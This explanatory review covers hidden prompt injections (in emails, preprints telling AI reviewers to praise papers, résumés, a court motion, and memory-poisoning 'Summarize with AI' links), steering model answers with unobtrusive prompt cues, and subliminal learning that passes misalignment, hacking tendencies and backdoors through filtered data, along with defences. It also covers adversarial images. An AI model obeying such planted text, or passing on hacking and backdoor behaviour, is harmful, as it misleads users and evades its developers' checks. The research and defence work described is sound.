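A search that Microsoft designed to catch hidden AI instructions in email flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The high volume lasted until mid-May, with a pause every weekend.

Almost all the messages came from senders whose names suggested business loans. Microsoft examined a sample and found no instructions to AI models. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word would miss it but the recipient would still see it as normal.

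The trick was meant to make software misread a message that the person read correctly. Microsoft's own filters still flagged over 99% of the messages for other reasons, such as the sender's reputation. The case also shows that counting invisible characters is a poor way to measure prompt injection.

### Papers, résumés and a court filing

Hidden instructions are more common where someone expects an AI model to judge their work. In 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 scientific preprints with instructions in white or tiny type for AI reviewers to give only positive reviews, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Some authors said they had set a trap for reviewers who secretly used AI. Zhicheng Lin, who analysed 18 such manuscripts, rejected this defence. Lin argued that someone setting a trap would tell the model not to review the paper, whereas these instructions all benefited the authors.

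Search Engine Journal describes a study in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues hid instructions in 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini, collecting 42,000 outputs. Instructions to write a positive review, to refuse the task or to send the reviewer to another website each succeeded more than 98% of the time. The result for positive reviews is hard to judge without reviews of clean copies for comparison, because chatbots may praise many papers without being told to. But they would seldom refuse a review or recommend an unrelated website unless instructed to.

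These rates are far above the 8% that Khodayari and colleagues found. Torrielli and colleagues wrote their instructions for the task the models were doing, whereas most people who write web injections don't know what a visiting model has been asked to do and probably never test whether their text works.

Job applicants have a similar incentive. Mohan Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in about 1% of 196,682 résumés, making it over a thousand times as common there as on the web. More than 90% of these passages contained no instructions, only blocks of keywords that might make the applicant look more suitable. These keyword blocks are not prompt injections in the usual sense, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss them.

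According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found 31 companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons included a second request in the link, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This could affect the assistant's recommendations in later conversations.

In July 2026, a man suing a medical group in Connecticut filed a motion containing an instruction in three-point white type that told any AI model processing the motion to agree with it. The court noticed unusually large blank areas on some pages. The man said he had been checking whether the court used AI. The judge sanctioned him in August, ruling that it made no difference that the hidden message had failed to influence anyone.

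## Weak cues in ordinary text and training data

A hidden instruction's purpose is usually plain once someone finds it, but text can also shift a model's answer without containing any instruction. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put irrelevant text in front of a question and varied details that should not have mattered, such as which animals a list named or where a typo fell. Each of these details is a cue, meaning that it shifts the answer without giving an instruction or relevant evidence. A single cue often has little effect, but by combining many that pushed the same way, the researchers could often decide what the model would say.

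Small effects can also add up in training. A model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's preferences from examples with no visible connection to those preferences.

### Lists, paraphrases, typos and metadata

Boix-Adsera and Tessler used four kinds of irrelevant text:

| Text before the question | Places that vary | Options in each place |
|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 10 | 200 |
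| Story about a walk, reworded | 20 sentences | 10 |
| The same story with typos | 20 sentences | 6 |
| Technical data about a request | 12 fields | 6 |

After the text, the model had to choose between two answers to one of three questions: whether it preferred the number 5 or 7, whether causing one harm to prevent five greater ones is right, or whether it was conscious.

The reworded story alone has 10²⁰ versions, far too many to test. The researchers instead ran 12,000 random versions of each text, recorded the log-odds L of one answer over the other, and fitted a simple sum:

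L ≈ β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + βₙ(sₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, sᵢ is the option in place i, and βᵢ(sᵢ) is that option's score. The score is roughly the average log-odds when the option is present minus the average over all versions. Each paraphrase appears in about 1,200 of the 12,000 stories, so even a small effect stands out from the variation that the other sentences cause.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested the formula by predicting the log-odds for prompts left out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variation in log-odds between those prompts that the formula predicts. Across 16 models and all 12 pairings of text and question, the median R² was about 0.75, and most values lay between 0.54 and 0.93. The formula did worst on typos and best on the technical data.

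Part of what the formula misses comes from interactions, where the effect of one cue depends on another. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers filled each of ten places in a list with one of two animals and measured all 1,024 possible lists. The separate effects of the animals accounted for 87.3% of the variation. Adding the interactions between pairs raised this to 96.8%.

Such a formula makes it easy to search for extreme prompts by choosing the options with the highest or lowest scores. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested the 100 prompts with the most extreme predictions in each direction and kept the best. On average, the log-odds of the highest and lowest prompts differed by about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts.

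A rough calculation shows why the ratio is so large. Suppose the scores of a sentence's ten paraphrases have a standard deviation of σ. In a random story of 20 sentences, high and low scores partly cancel, so the total typically varies by σ × √20, about 4.5σ. The best of ten paraphrases usually scores about 1.5σ above the average and the worst about 1.5σ below it. Replacing the worst with the best in all 20 sentences therefore raises the total by about 62σ, nearly 14 times the random variation. With six options per sentence, the ratio would be about 11. Small changes to pixels add up in the same way.

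Ordinary testing would therefore almost never reveal the effect. If the two extremes are ten standard deviations apart, each is about five standard deviations from the average. On a normal curve, only one random prompt in 3.5 million would be that extreme in a given direction.

### How weak each cue is

The main example in *Model Hypnosis* uses a shorter story of six sentences, followed by the question about harm. With the original wording, the model Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a probability of 6%. After the researchers had reworded all six sentences, the probability was 99.93%. In log-odds, the two figures are

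ln(0.06/0.94) ≈ −2.75 and ln(0.9993/0.0007) ≈ 7.26

The difference is about 10.0, or 1.67 per sentence. Each rewording therefore multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 5.3 on average. If all six had contributed equally, the probability would have risen like this:

| Sentences reworded | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 99.93% |

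Two rewordings would have been enough to reverse the model's usual answer, so these cues are not weak. A shift of 1.67 corresponds to a d of about 0.9, more than four times the upper bound of 0.2 for the influence of unseen stimuli on people's choices, though d is hard to compare between people and models. The cues are still inconspicuous, because a reader would see no reason why a "winding path" and a "winding way" should lead to different moral judgements.

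The word "weak" fits some of the results on commercial models better. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models do not reveal exact probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking for 100 new answers to each of the final prompts:

| Model and cues | Answer | Lowest | Highest | Log-odds per cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
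| Claude Sonnet 5, ten animals | It is conscious | 0% | 100% | too extreme to estimate |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ten animals | It prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ten theme words | It disagrees with causing the one harm | 8% | 76% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, typos in 20 sentences | The one harm is right | 31% | 87% | 0.14 |

The last column divides the difference between the two prompts by the number of cues. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the average typo changed the log-odds by 0.14, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 53%. That is an effect size (d) of about 0.07, well within the range that the evidence has not ruled out for people. Twenty such typos together still reversed the model's usual answer.

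### Limits of this kind of steering

To choose questions for the commercial models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler first tried random prompts on each model, then concentrated on questions where the model sometimes gave each answer. Finding the cues took another 2,500 to 12,000 prompts per model. The results show that inconspicuous cues can control some of these models' answers, but not how many, because the questions were not chosen at random.

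A large shift in log-odds may not change a model's answer if the model is already nearly certain, and many combinations in the study had large shifts without reversing the answer. Animal lists reversed the answer for most models and questions, and the other kinds of text did so less often.

All the answers were forced choices with few consequences. A preference for 5 over 7 is trivial, and a model may have no settled view on whether it is conscious. Nobody has shown that paraphrases or typos can make an agent buy the wrong product or send out a file when the user's request gives it a strong reason to do something else.

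Some of the cues are also more relevant than they look. The list that made one model approve of causing harm included a wasp, a rat, a viper and a vulture, while the list for the opposite answer included a penguin and a red panda. Chimpanzees, whales and dolphins made models more likely to call themselves conscious. People might well respond to such associations too. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that each cue may have a weak but real connection with one of the answers, though that explanation works less well for the position of a typo.

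The study had no human control group, so it cannot show that people would be unaffected, and nobody tested what readers notice. Some of the paraphrases are stilted (a small stream becomes a "diminutive waterway"), so a reader might find the style odd without suspecting its purpose. A direct comparison would require giving each version of the story to a separate group of people and asking them all the same question. Detecting a shift from 50% to 59%, the upper bound for unseen stimuli, would take nearly 500 people per version.

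Prompts found on one model often pushed other models in the same direction. For most pairs among the 16 non-reasoning models, the first model's highest-scoring prompt also scored above its lowest-scoring prompt on the second model. This test is lenient because it requires only the right order, not a reversed answer, and chance would satisfy it half the time. Animal lists passed reliably, as did some paraphrases and technical data, but typos did not. This may be because models learn similar associations with animals but differ more in how they respond to misspelt words.

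The effect of each animal also stayed nearly the same when the researchers reworded the sentence introducing the list in 15 ways, although the model's overall preference for 5 or 7 shifted. They did not reword the cues themselves, as a paraphrasing defence would.

### A preference passed on through numbers

The cues in *Model Hypnosis* act only while they are in the prompt, but training can make an influence permanent. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher, and filter that output to remove anything unwanted. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that the student can acquire a trait of the teacher even after such filtering, which they call subliminal learning.

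In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that had not been told it loved owls had no comparable effect, so the preference did not come simply from training on numbers.

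Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave more broadly, and had this teacher produce number lists. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave harmful or hostile answers to neutral questions in about 10% of cases, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the training data was worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and everything an AI judge flagged as suspicious.

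Cloud and colleagues checked whether the numbers contained some obscure reference to owls. They read the most frequent replies and asked an AI judge, but neither method reliably found the trait. When they put the number lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change.

The strongest evidence against the numbers containing a hidden reference to owls is that the effect depends on which models are involved. Numbers from one model generally had no effect on a student of another type. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly started from the same initial weights. If the numbers referred to owls in some general code, unrelated models should have been able to learn that code too.

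Cloud and colleagues also prove that a shared starting point is enough for some transmission. The core of the argument is short if the student learns by reducing its squared error. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let δ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. On any set of inputs, this change alters the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. A student that learns to match those outputs takes its first step in the direction JᵀJδ. The agreement between this step and the teacher's own change is

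δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student does not initially move away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student whose initial weights differ from the teacher's has a different J, so the product can be positive or negative.

The proof covers only one very small training step, whereas real training takes many, and it does not give the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, but the owl-loving teacher got its preference from an instruction in its prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found similar transmission from teachers that acquired their preference through training.

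### Rival explanations

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* offered an early explanation in 2025. When a model becomes more likely to say "owl", certain numbers also become more likely, because the model's output layer ties them together. The teacher then uses those numbers more often, and a student that learns to use them becomes more likely to say "owl". Later work found that the trait still passes to the student when the training data leave out the linked numbers, so they cannot fully explain the effect.

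In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) give a more general account, in which many training examples each contribute slightly. They observe that a model's log-probabilities behave almost linearly, so small influences on them add up. Their method, logit-linear selection, uses an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, rather than data written by a teacher model. For each pair, it calculates how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" would increase the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A student trained only on the pairs with the largest increases behaves somewhat as if it had received the instruction.

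According to lecture notes from MIT, such data mostly amplify tendencies the model already has and do not add new information. This would help explain why a few thousand number lists can produce a preference for owls in a student model, because the model already has information about owls and about how text expresses fondness for them.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside the student. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. Blank and colleagues found that telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and that training on the numbers the teacher outputs gives the student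 a similar vector.

They tested this by removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, and almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they undid the change along the student's vector, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The account also predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, students mostly learned from numbers the preferences that a steering vector could induce directly, and they did not learn the four that it could not induce at all. Unrelated models arrange their activations differently, so a vector that represents "cats" in one would mean little in another.

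These two explanations are compatible, because the log-linear account describes how small influences accumulate over many examples and the steering vector describes the result.

Transfer between unrelated models is harder to classify. Logit-linear selection works on student models of other types. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that favourable views of Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin also passed between model families through normal-looking text. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in this kind of text, and people and AI judges could often identify them. This is therefore a case of very subtle content, unlike the number lists.

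### Whether the effect is an artefact of cheap training

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the phenomenon depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix, built from two thin matrices. The rank sets how thin they are. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

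Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is fragile. In their tests, the preference transferred best at intermediate ranks, faded at very low and very high ones, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on context. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training, but 12.9% of the time without it.

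Later tests contradict the claim about LoRA. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference through a steering vector instead of an instruction, which made the signal stronger. The preference then passed to the student under full fine-tuning and in models where earlier attempts had failed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a similar result for students trained on 100,000 number lists. The log-probability they assigned to the teacher's answer rose on average by 3.87 at LoRA rank 8 and by 3.42 at rank 256.

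*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference best. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank 1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

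With 500,000 examples, however, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Students at higher ranks that made 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples learned less of the preference than students that made two passes over 25,800 different ones.

A simple sum fits this result. Suppose each example has one unit of influence, with 1% pointing towards cats and the rest in a random direction. Over 10,000 examples, the shared parts add up to 100 units and the random parts to about √10,000, or 100. Over 500,000 examples, the shared parts reach 5,000 and the random parts only about 700. Repeating the first 10,000 examples 50 times multiplies both totals by 50, so they stay about equal. Real training is more complicated than a sum, but this example shows why variety could matter more than repetition.

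Feng and colleagues suggest that low ranks help for a related reason. A student with few adjustable numbers cannot memorise thousands of lists, so it has to learn something simple that they have in common, such as the teacher's preference. Other ways of restricting the student had the same effect, including penalties that keep its weights close to their original values. Developers often use such penalties to limit side effects, but here they increased the transfer of the teacher's preference.

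These results come from the learning rate that transmitted the preference most strongly in each case, so they are better evidence that transmission can happen than that it usually does. They also don't contradict the finding about context, because Feng and colleagues tested their students with the same standard introduction used in training.

Most of this research concerns favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that more complex traits can also pass, including better letter counting, a tendency to hack in a simulated agent task, and a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger). They report that success depended heavily on the exact set-up.

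### Finding a trait nobody has named

Reading training data is not a reliable way to tell what behaviour it will produce. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), human participants asked to identify the behaviour a dataset would produce were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An AI auditor was right 57% of the time.

Many methods for blocking subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that works without this knowledge. It relies on the teacher's trait affecting everything it writes, while different tasks call for different skills. The researchers have one teacher produce several datasets, each for a different task, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each dataset and compare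 how the weights change.

Suppose there are three sets of data. Along the direction of the trait, the weights move by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9, and along the direction of some skill by 2, 5 and 8. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. But the trait's movements have a variance of only 0.02 and the skill's a variance of 6. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, and the trait now dominates by 60 to 1. The full method does the same for all directions at once:

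û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change in the weights, S is the covariance matrix of the changes across the sets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. The researchers identify the trait by moving a model's weights far along û and reading what it writes. In their tests on animal preferences, the model began to mention the preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the same direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

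The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, which someone who downloads a single dataset does not have. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait too inconsistent for their method to find would also be too unreliable to cause much harm. That seems doubtful for a backdoor, because a model could behave normally on almost all inputs and still do damage when the trigger appears. Pushing the model along û might reveal nothing unless the tester happened to include the trigger.

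Another approach starts from a single dataset and searches for the instruction that would best explain it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this search detected sycophancy and misalignment in data that researchers had chosen by logit-linear selection. On randomly chosen data it almost always returned a generic instruction, which suggests few false alarms. Morgulis and Hewitt did something similar with activations, recovering a close match to the teacher's steering vector from the teacher's number lists alone. The model could then describe the hidden preference in words. Both methods use the data as a whole, so they don't depend on finding a suspicious example.

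### Many small effects in one direction

Steering by cues and subliminal learning both add up many small effects. In a prompt, the cues' scores sum to a shift in the log-odds. In training, thousands of examples each change the student model's weights slightly, and the changes they share accumulate while the others largely cancel.

Small effects can point the same way because someone selects the cues or because the examples share a source. Boix-Adsera and Tessler had to measure thousands of prompts and pick out the cues that agreed. Subliminal learning needs no selection, because a single teacher model wrote all the examples and its preference slightly affects each one. Selected numbers can also influence a model without training. The number lists that Cloud and colleagues put into a prompt had no effect, but the Bau Lab researchers made a model more likely to favour owls by prompting it with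 numbers chosen for their link to the word.

In both cases, checking the parts one at a time is a poor way to find the problem. A tester who suspected the typos that steered GPT-5.6 Terra could test them one sentence at a time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53%, the tester would need about 3,400 answers to each of the two versions of a sentence, and that would cover only one of the 20 cues.

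## Why people and models respond differently to small changes

Showing people the images that fool models is the most direct test of whether the same small changes affect people. Several groups have done this and found that people lean towards the model's wrong answer, though far less than models do.

### Images built for models, shown to people

An attacker cannot calculate a gradient for a brain, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues calculated each perturbation on ten image classifiers at once and hoped it would also work on people. They gave each classifier a filter that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the human eye does, so that the perturbation could not depend on detail people would miss.

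The 38 participants sorted photographs into two categories, such as cats and dogs. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds before a rapid series of masks covered it. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which makes a small effect from the perturbation easier to measure. The perturbations had an ε of 32 out of 255, large enough for people to notice.

As a control, the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. A flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the image. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two other classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images, while attacks with unflipped perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

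People made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference in error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of the same design. Elsayed and colleagues also ran a test in which both answers were wrong. Participants saw, for instance, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the animal the image had been altered towards more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the perturbation did more than hide important parts of the picture.

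Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time pressure and lowered ε to between 2 and 16. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. For example, both might show an omelette, with one altered to make networks answer "cat" and the other altered to make them answer "truck". Some blocks asked people which picture looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture. Another experiment paired each altered image with a control that had the same perturbation flipped left to right.

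About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. They picked the image that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in one experiment and 56% in the other two, averaged over all values of ε. At ε = 2, the rate in the cat-or-truck experiment was 52%. A network that the researchers had not used to build the perturbations favoured the predicted image 85.3% of the time. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024), Elsayed and Mozer write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

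In log-odds, going from 50% to 52% is a shift of 0.08, while going from 50% to 85.3% is a shift of 1.76, about 22 times as large. A shift of 0.08 matters only when nothing else decides the answer. This fits another finding by Veerabadran and colleagues, that people made few errors when labeling single altered images, even at ε = 16.

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether people and networks respond to such images in similar ways. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate which label a machine would give, even to pictures resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from colours and the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such design features, agreement fell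 to near chance. Their objection applies less to a comparison of two nearly identical photographs, where a superficial feature such as overall colour offers few clues.

### Changes that do alter what people see

Perturbations built on *robust* models affect people much more strongly. Developers train these models on adversarial examples labeled with the right answers, so that the models learn to keep their answers when an image changes slightly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust and ordinary versions of the same network to alter photographs. They showed 119 people the altered photographs, each image for 200 milliseconds and without a visual mask, and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen.

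They limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each colour value. On a scale where values run from 0 to 1, the total is

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart by this measure. Changes of size 30 from a robust model stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had hardly any effect.

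A change totaling 30 is visible. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each image, it moves every value by about 20 steps out of 255, which is more than the 16 at which volunteers in two earlier detection studies noticed many of the altered images. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier demonstration that above a total of about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting another object into the picture. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tried blending in a photograph of the target animal, but a change of the same size made this way had no effect. Changes made using the robust model depicted a second animal more effectively for their size, but people were still responding to something visible.

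The changes of 32 steps in the brief-view experiment were also visible, and so were many of those at 16. It is less certain whether people could see the changes at ε = 2. At ε = 4, volunteers in one of the detection studies did no better than guessing. Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two briefly shown images were identical, and at a total change of 1, accuracy was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. But Veerabadran and colleagues' participants could compare the two pictures for as long as they wanted, which makes differences easier to spot. The 52% result is the best evidence that an imperceptible perturbation can push people in the same direction as a model, though the effect is very small.

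### How much of image space counts as a cat

One explanation for the gap is geometric. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studied all the possible images that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. Its main tests used images of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 colour values and so can vary in 3,072 independent directions.

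Nobody can list all the images a network would confidently call a cat, so the researchers sampled them. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passed 90%, then repeated this from many starting points. Next they estimated how many directions the resulting images spread into, using a measure called the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

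Each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions. If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3.

The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On larger images with 150,528 values each, a standard network's categories spread across more than 130,000 directions, while the photographs spread across about 20.

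Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to explain why this would put every image close to every category. Represent a category as a stretched ball with d dimensions, placed at random among all possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ball is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ball's average radius. The first term comes from comparing the image with the centre of the ball. In each direction their squared difference averages 1/6. In the d directions where the ball extends, one can move within it to match the image, so only the other D − d directions add distance. The second term allows for a ball that is too narrow to reach all the way.

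With d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, close to the 512 between two random images. With d = 3,060, the first term is only 2. In the researchers' simulation, which included the second term, the squared distance fell from about 500 for thin sets to about 50 for full ones.

That is still too far for an attacker to reach. At ε = 8/255, the squared size of a perturbation on these small images is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The toy model therefore explains why a category that spreads in more directions is closer to any given image, but not why real categories are close enough for an attacker to reach.

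The researchers also tested 18 networks, from one that an attacker could fool on every image to some that were still right more than 70% of the time under attack. The more robust a network was, the fewer directions its categories spread into, down to about 250. The measured squared distance from random noise to a category rose from near zero in the most fragile networks to about 600 in the most robust. Almost all the sampled images looked like noise to a person. Only the most robust networks produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and only for the categories that spread into the fewest directions.

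The number of directions clearly correlates with fragility, but it may be as much a result of fragility as its cause. The sampling started from noise and stopped as soon as the network was confident. If a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the sampled images are still almost pure noise, and noise spreads into nearly all 3,072 directions. The relation is also uneven. One network answered correctly 43% of the time under attack, although its categories still spread into 1,397 to 3,016 directions. In the toy model, cutting the number of directions from 3,060 to 250 gives 92% of the distance that a category with 20 directions would have, yet the best networks still fail on more than a quarter of images.

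The figure for people is uncertain too, because it describes only the photographs in a collection, and people also recognise cats in sketches and badly speckled prints. Geometry describes precisely how models differ from people, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training produces such broad categories.

### Patterns that models use and people neglect

A second explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues, addresses that question. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, they argued in 2019 that models rely on patterns in images that predict the category well but that people do not perceive. If photographs of cats tend to contain slightly more of some fine texture, the model learns to use the texture as well as the ears, because training strengthens whatever improves accuracy. An attacker can then add the texture to a picture of a truck, without drawing any ears, to push the model towards classifying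 it as a cat.

People do respond slightly to perturbations, as they might if perturbations carry real information about the target category. Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from two kinds of network. One kind builds up its answer from small neighbouring areas of the picture, while the other can relate distant areas directly and relies somewhat more on shape. When people had to choose between the two for a given category, they clearly preferred perturbations from the second kind. These perturbations followed the edges in the original picture more closely, which suggests that people respond most to the part of an attack that alters shapes.

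The strongest support comes from robust training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared networks that differed only in their training. Perturbations made using the ordinary network barely affected people, while those made using the best robust version affected both people and other robust networks. Disrupting people as much as a second robust network took a change only about twice as large. In this test, training a network not to depend on fragile patterns removes most of the difference between networks and people, without adding anything else that brains have and networks lack.

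It is less clear that the fragile patterns are real features of the world. If they were, different networks should learn many of the same ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, studied networks that predict how areas of the human brain respond to pictures. Perturbations built on one ordinary network changed that network's predictions drastically but often did not transfer to others. Those built on robust networks transferred more widely and made changes that people could interpret. Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that did transfer between ordinary networks, but they calculated each one on ten networks at once, which favours patterns that networks share. Some fragile patterns are probably real, and others are quirks of a single network.

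Salvatore and colleagues object that a robust network's categories shrink as a whole, which goes beyond ignoring certain patterns. The two accounts seem compatible, because each fragile pattern gives an attacker another direction in which to raise the network's confidence, and a network that stopped using thousands of these patterns would lose that many directions.

Robust training does not make a network categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. One classifier might label an image a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and the researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers on the images. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time,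 while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more often. Because the images were not slightly altered photographs, the result is more about how people and models categorize images than about how they respond to small changes.

### What monkey neurons do with the same changes

Brains also differ from image classifiers in ways that could weaken an attack. Neurons respond a little differently each time the same picture appears, the eyes move several times a second, and later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones.

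Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* that adding noise like that of real neurons made vision and hearing networks more robust. The noise makes the responses to a clean input and an altered one overlap, so the network cannot reliably tell them apart.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the result at ε = 2. If people and the network received the same push and only noise weakened the effect on people, the noise would have to be about 20 times as large, relative to that push, to lower the rate from 85.3% to 52%. With that much noise, people would also struggle with ordinary photographs.

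In the available tests, looking at an image for longer gave people little protection. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found similar effects for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. When Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at the images with ε = 32 for as long as they wanted, people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the flipped control. Both tests used visible changes, so they don't show how extra time affects people's responses to faint ones.

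The most direct evidence on biological vision comes from monkeys. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. They fitted a network to the recordings and used it to calculate perturbations that should change each site's activity. They then showed the altered images to a monkey and refitted the network to the new recordings, repeating this cycle over six days.

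The researchers divided each response change by how much that neuron's or unit's response normally varies between pictures, so that they could compare neurons with network units. The monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks, even though the researchers knew the robust networks exactly and had only an approximate model of the monkey's brain.

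Changes far too small to turn one animal into another still had large effects on single sites. A total change of about 2.5, or under two steps per colour value if spread evenly, made a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as it normally did to its favourite. A total change of 10 raised the average response to such pictures to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category.

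Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that this does not show whether perception as a whole is fragile. A system can be robust even if its parts are not, and the brain may identify an object from the activity of many neurons together. They assume that the images did not fool the monkey, but Guo and colleagues had not tested what it saw. Guo and colleagues left open whether recognition is less robust than it seems or the brain corrects the errors of single neurons.

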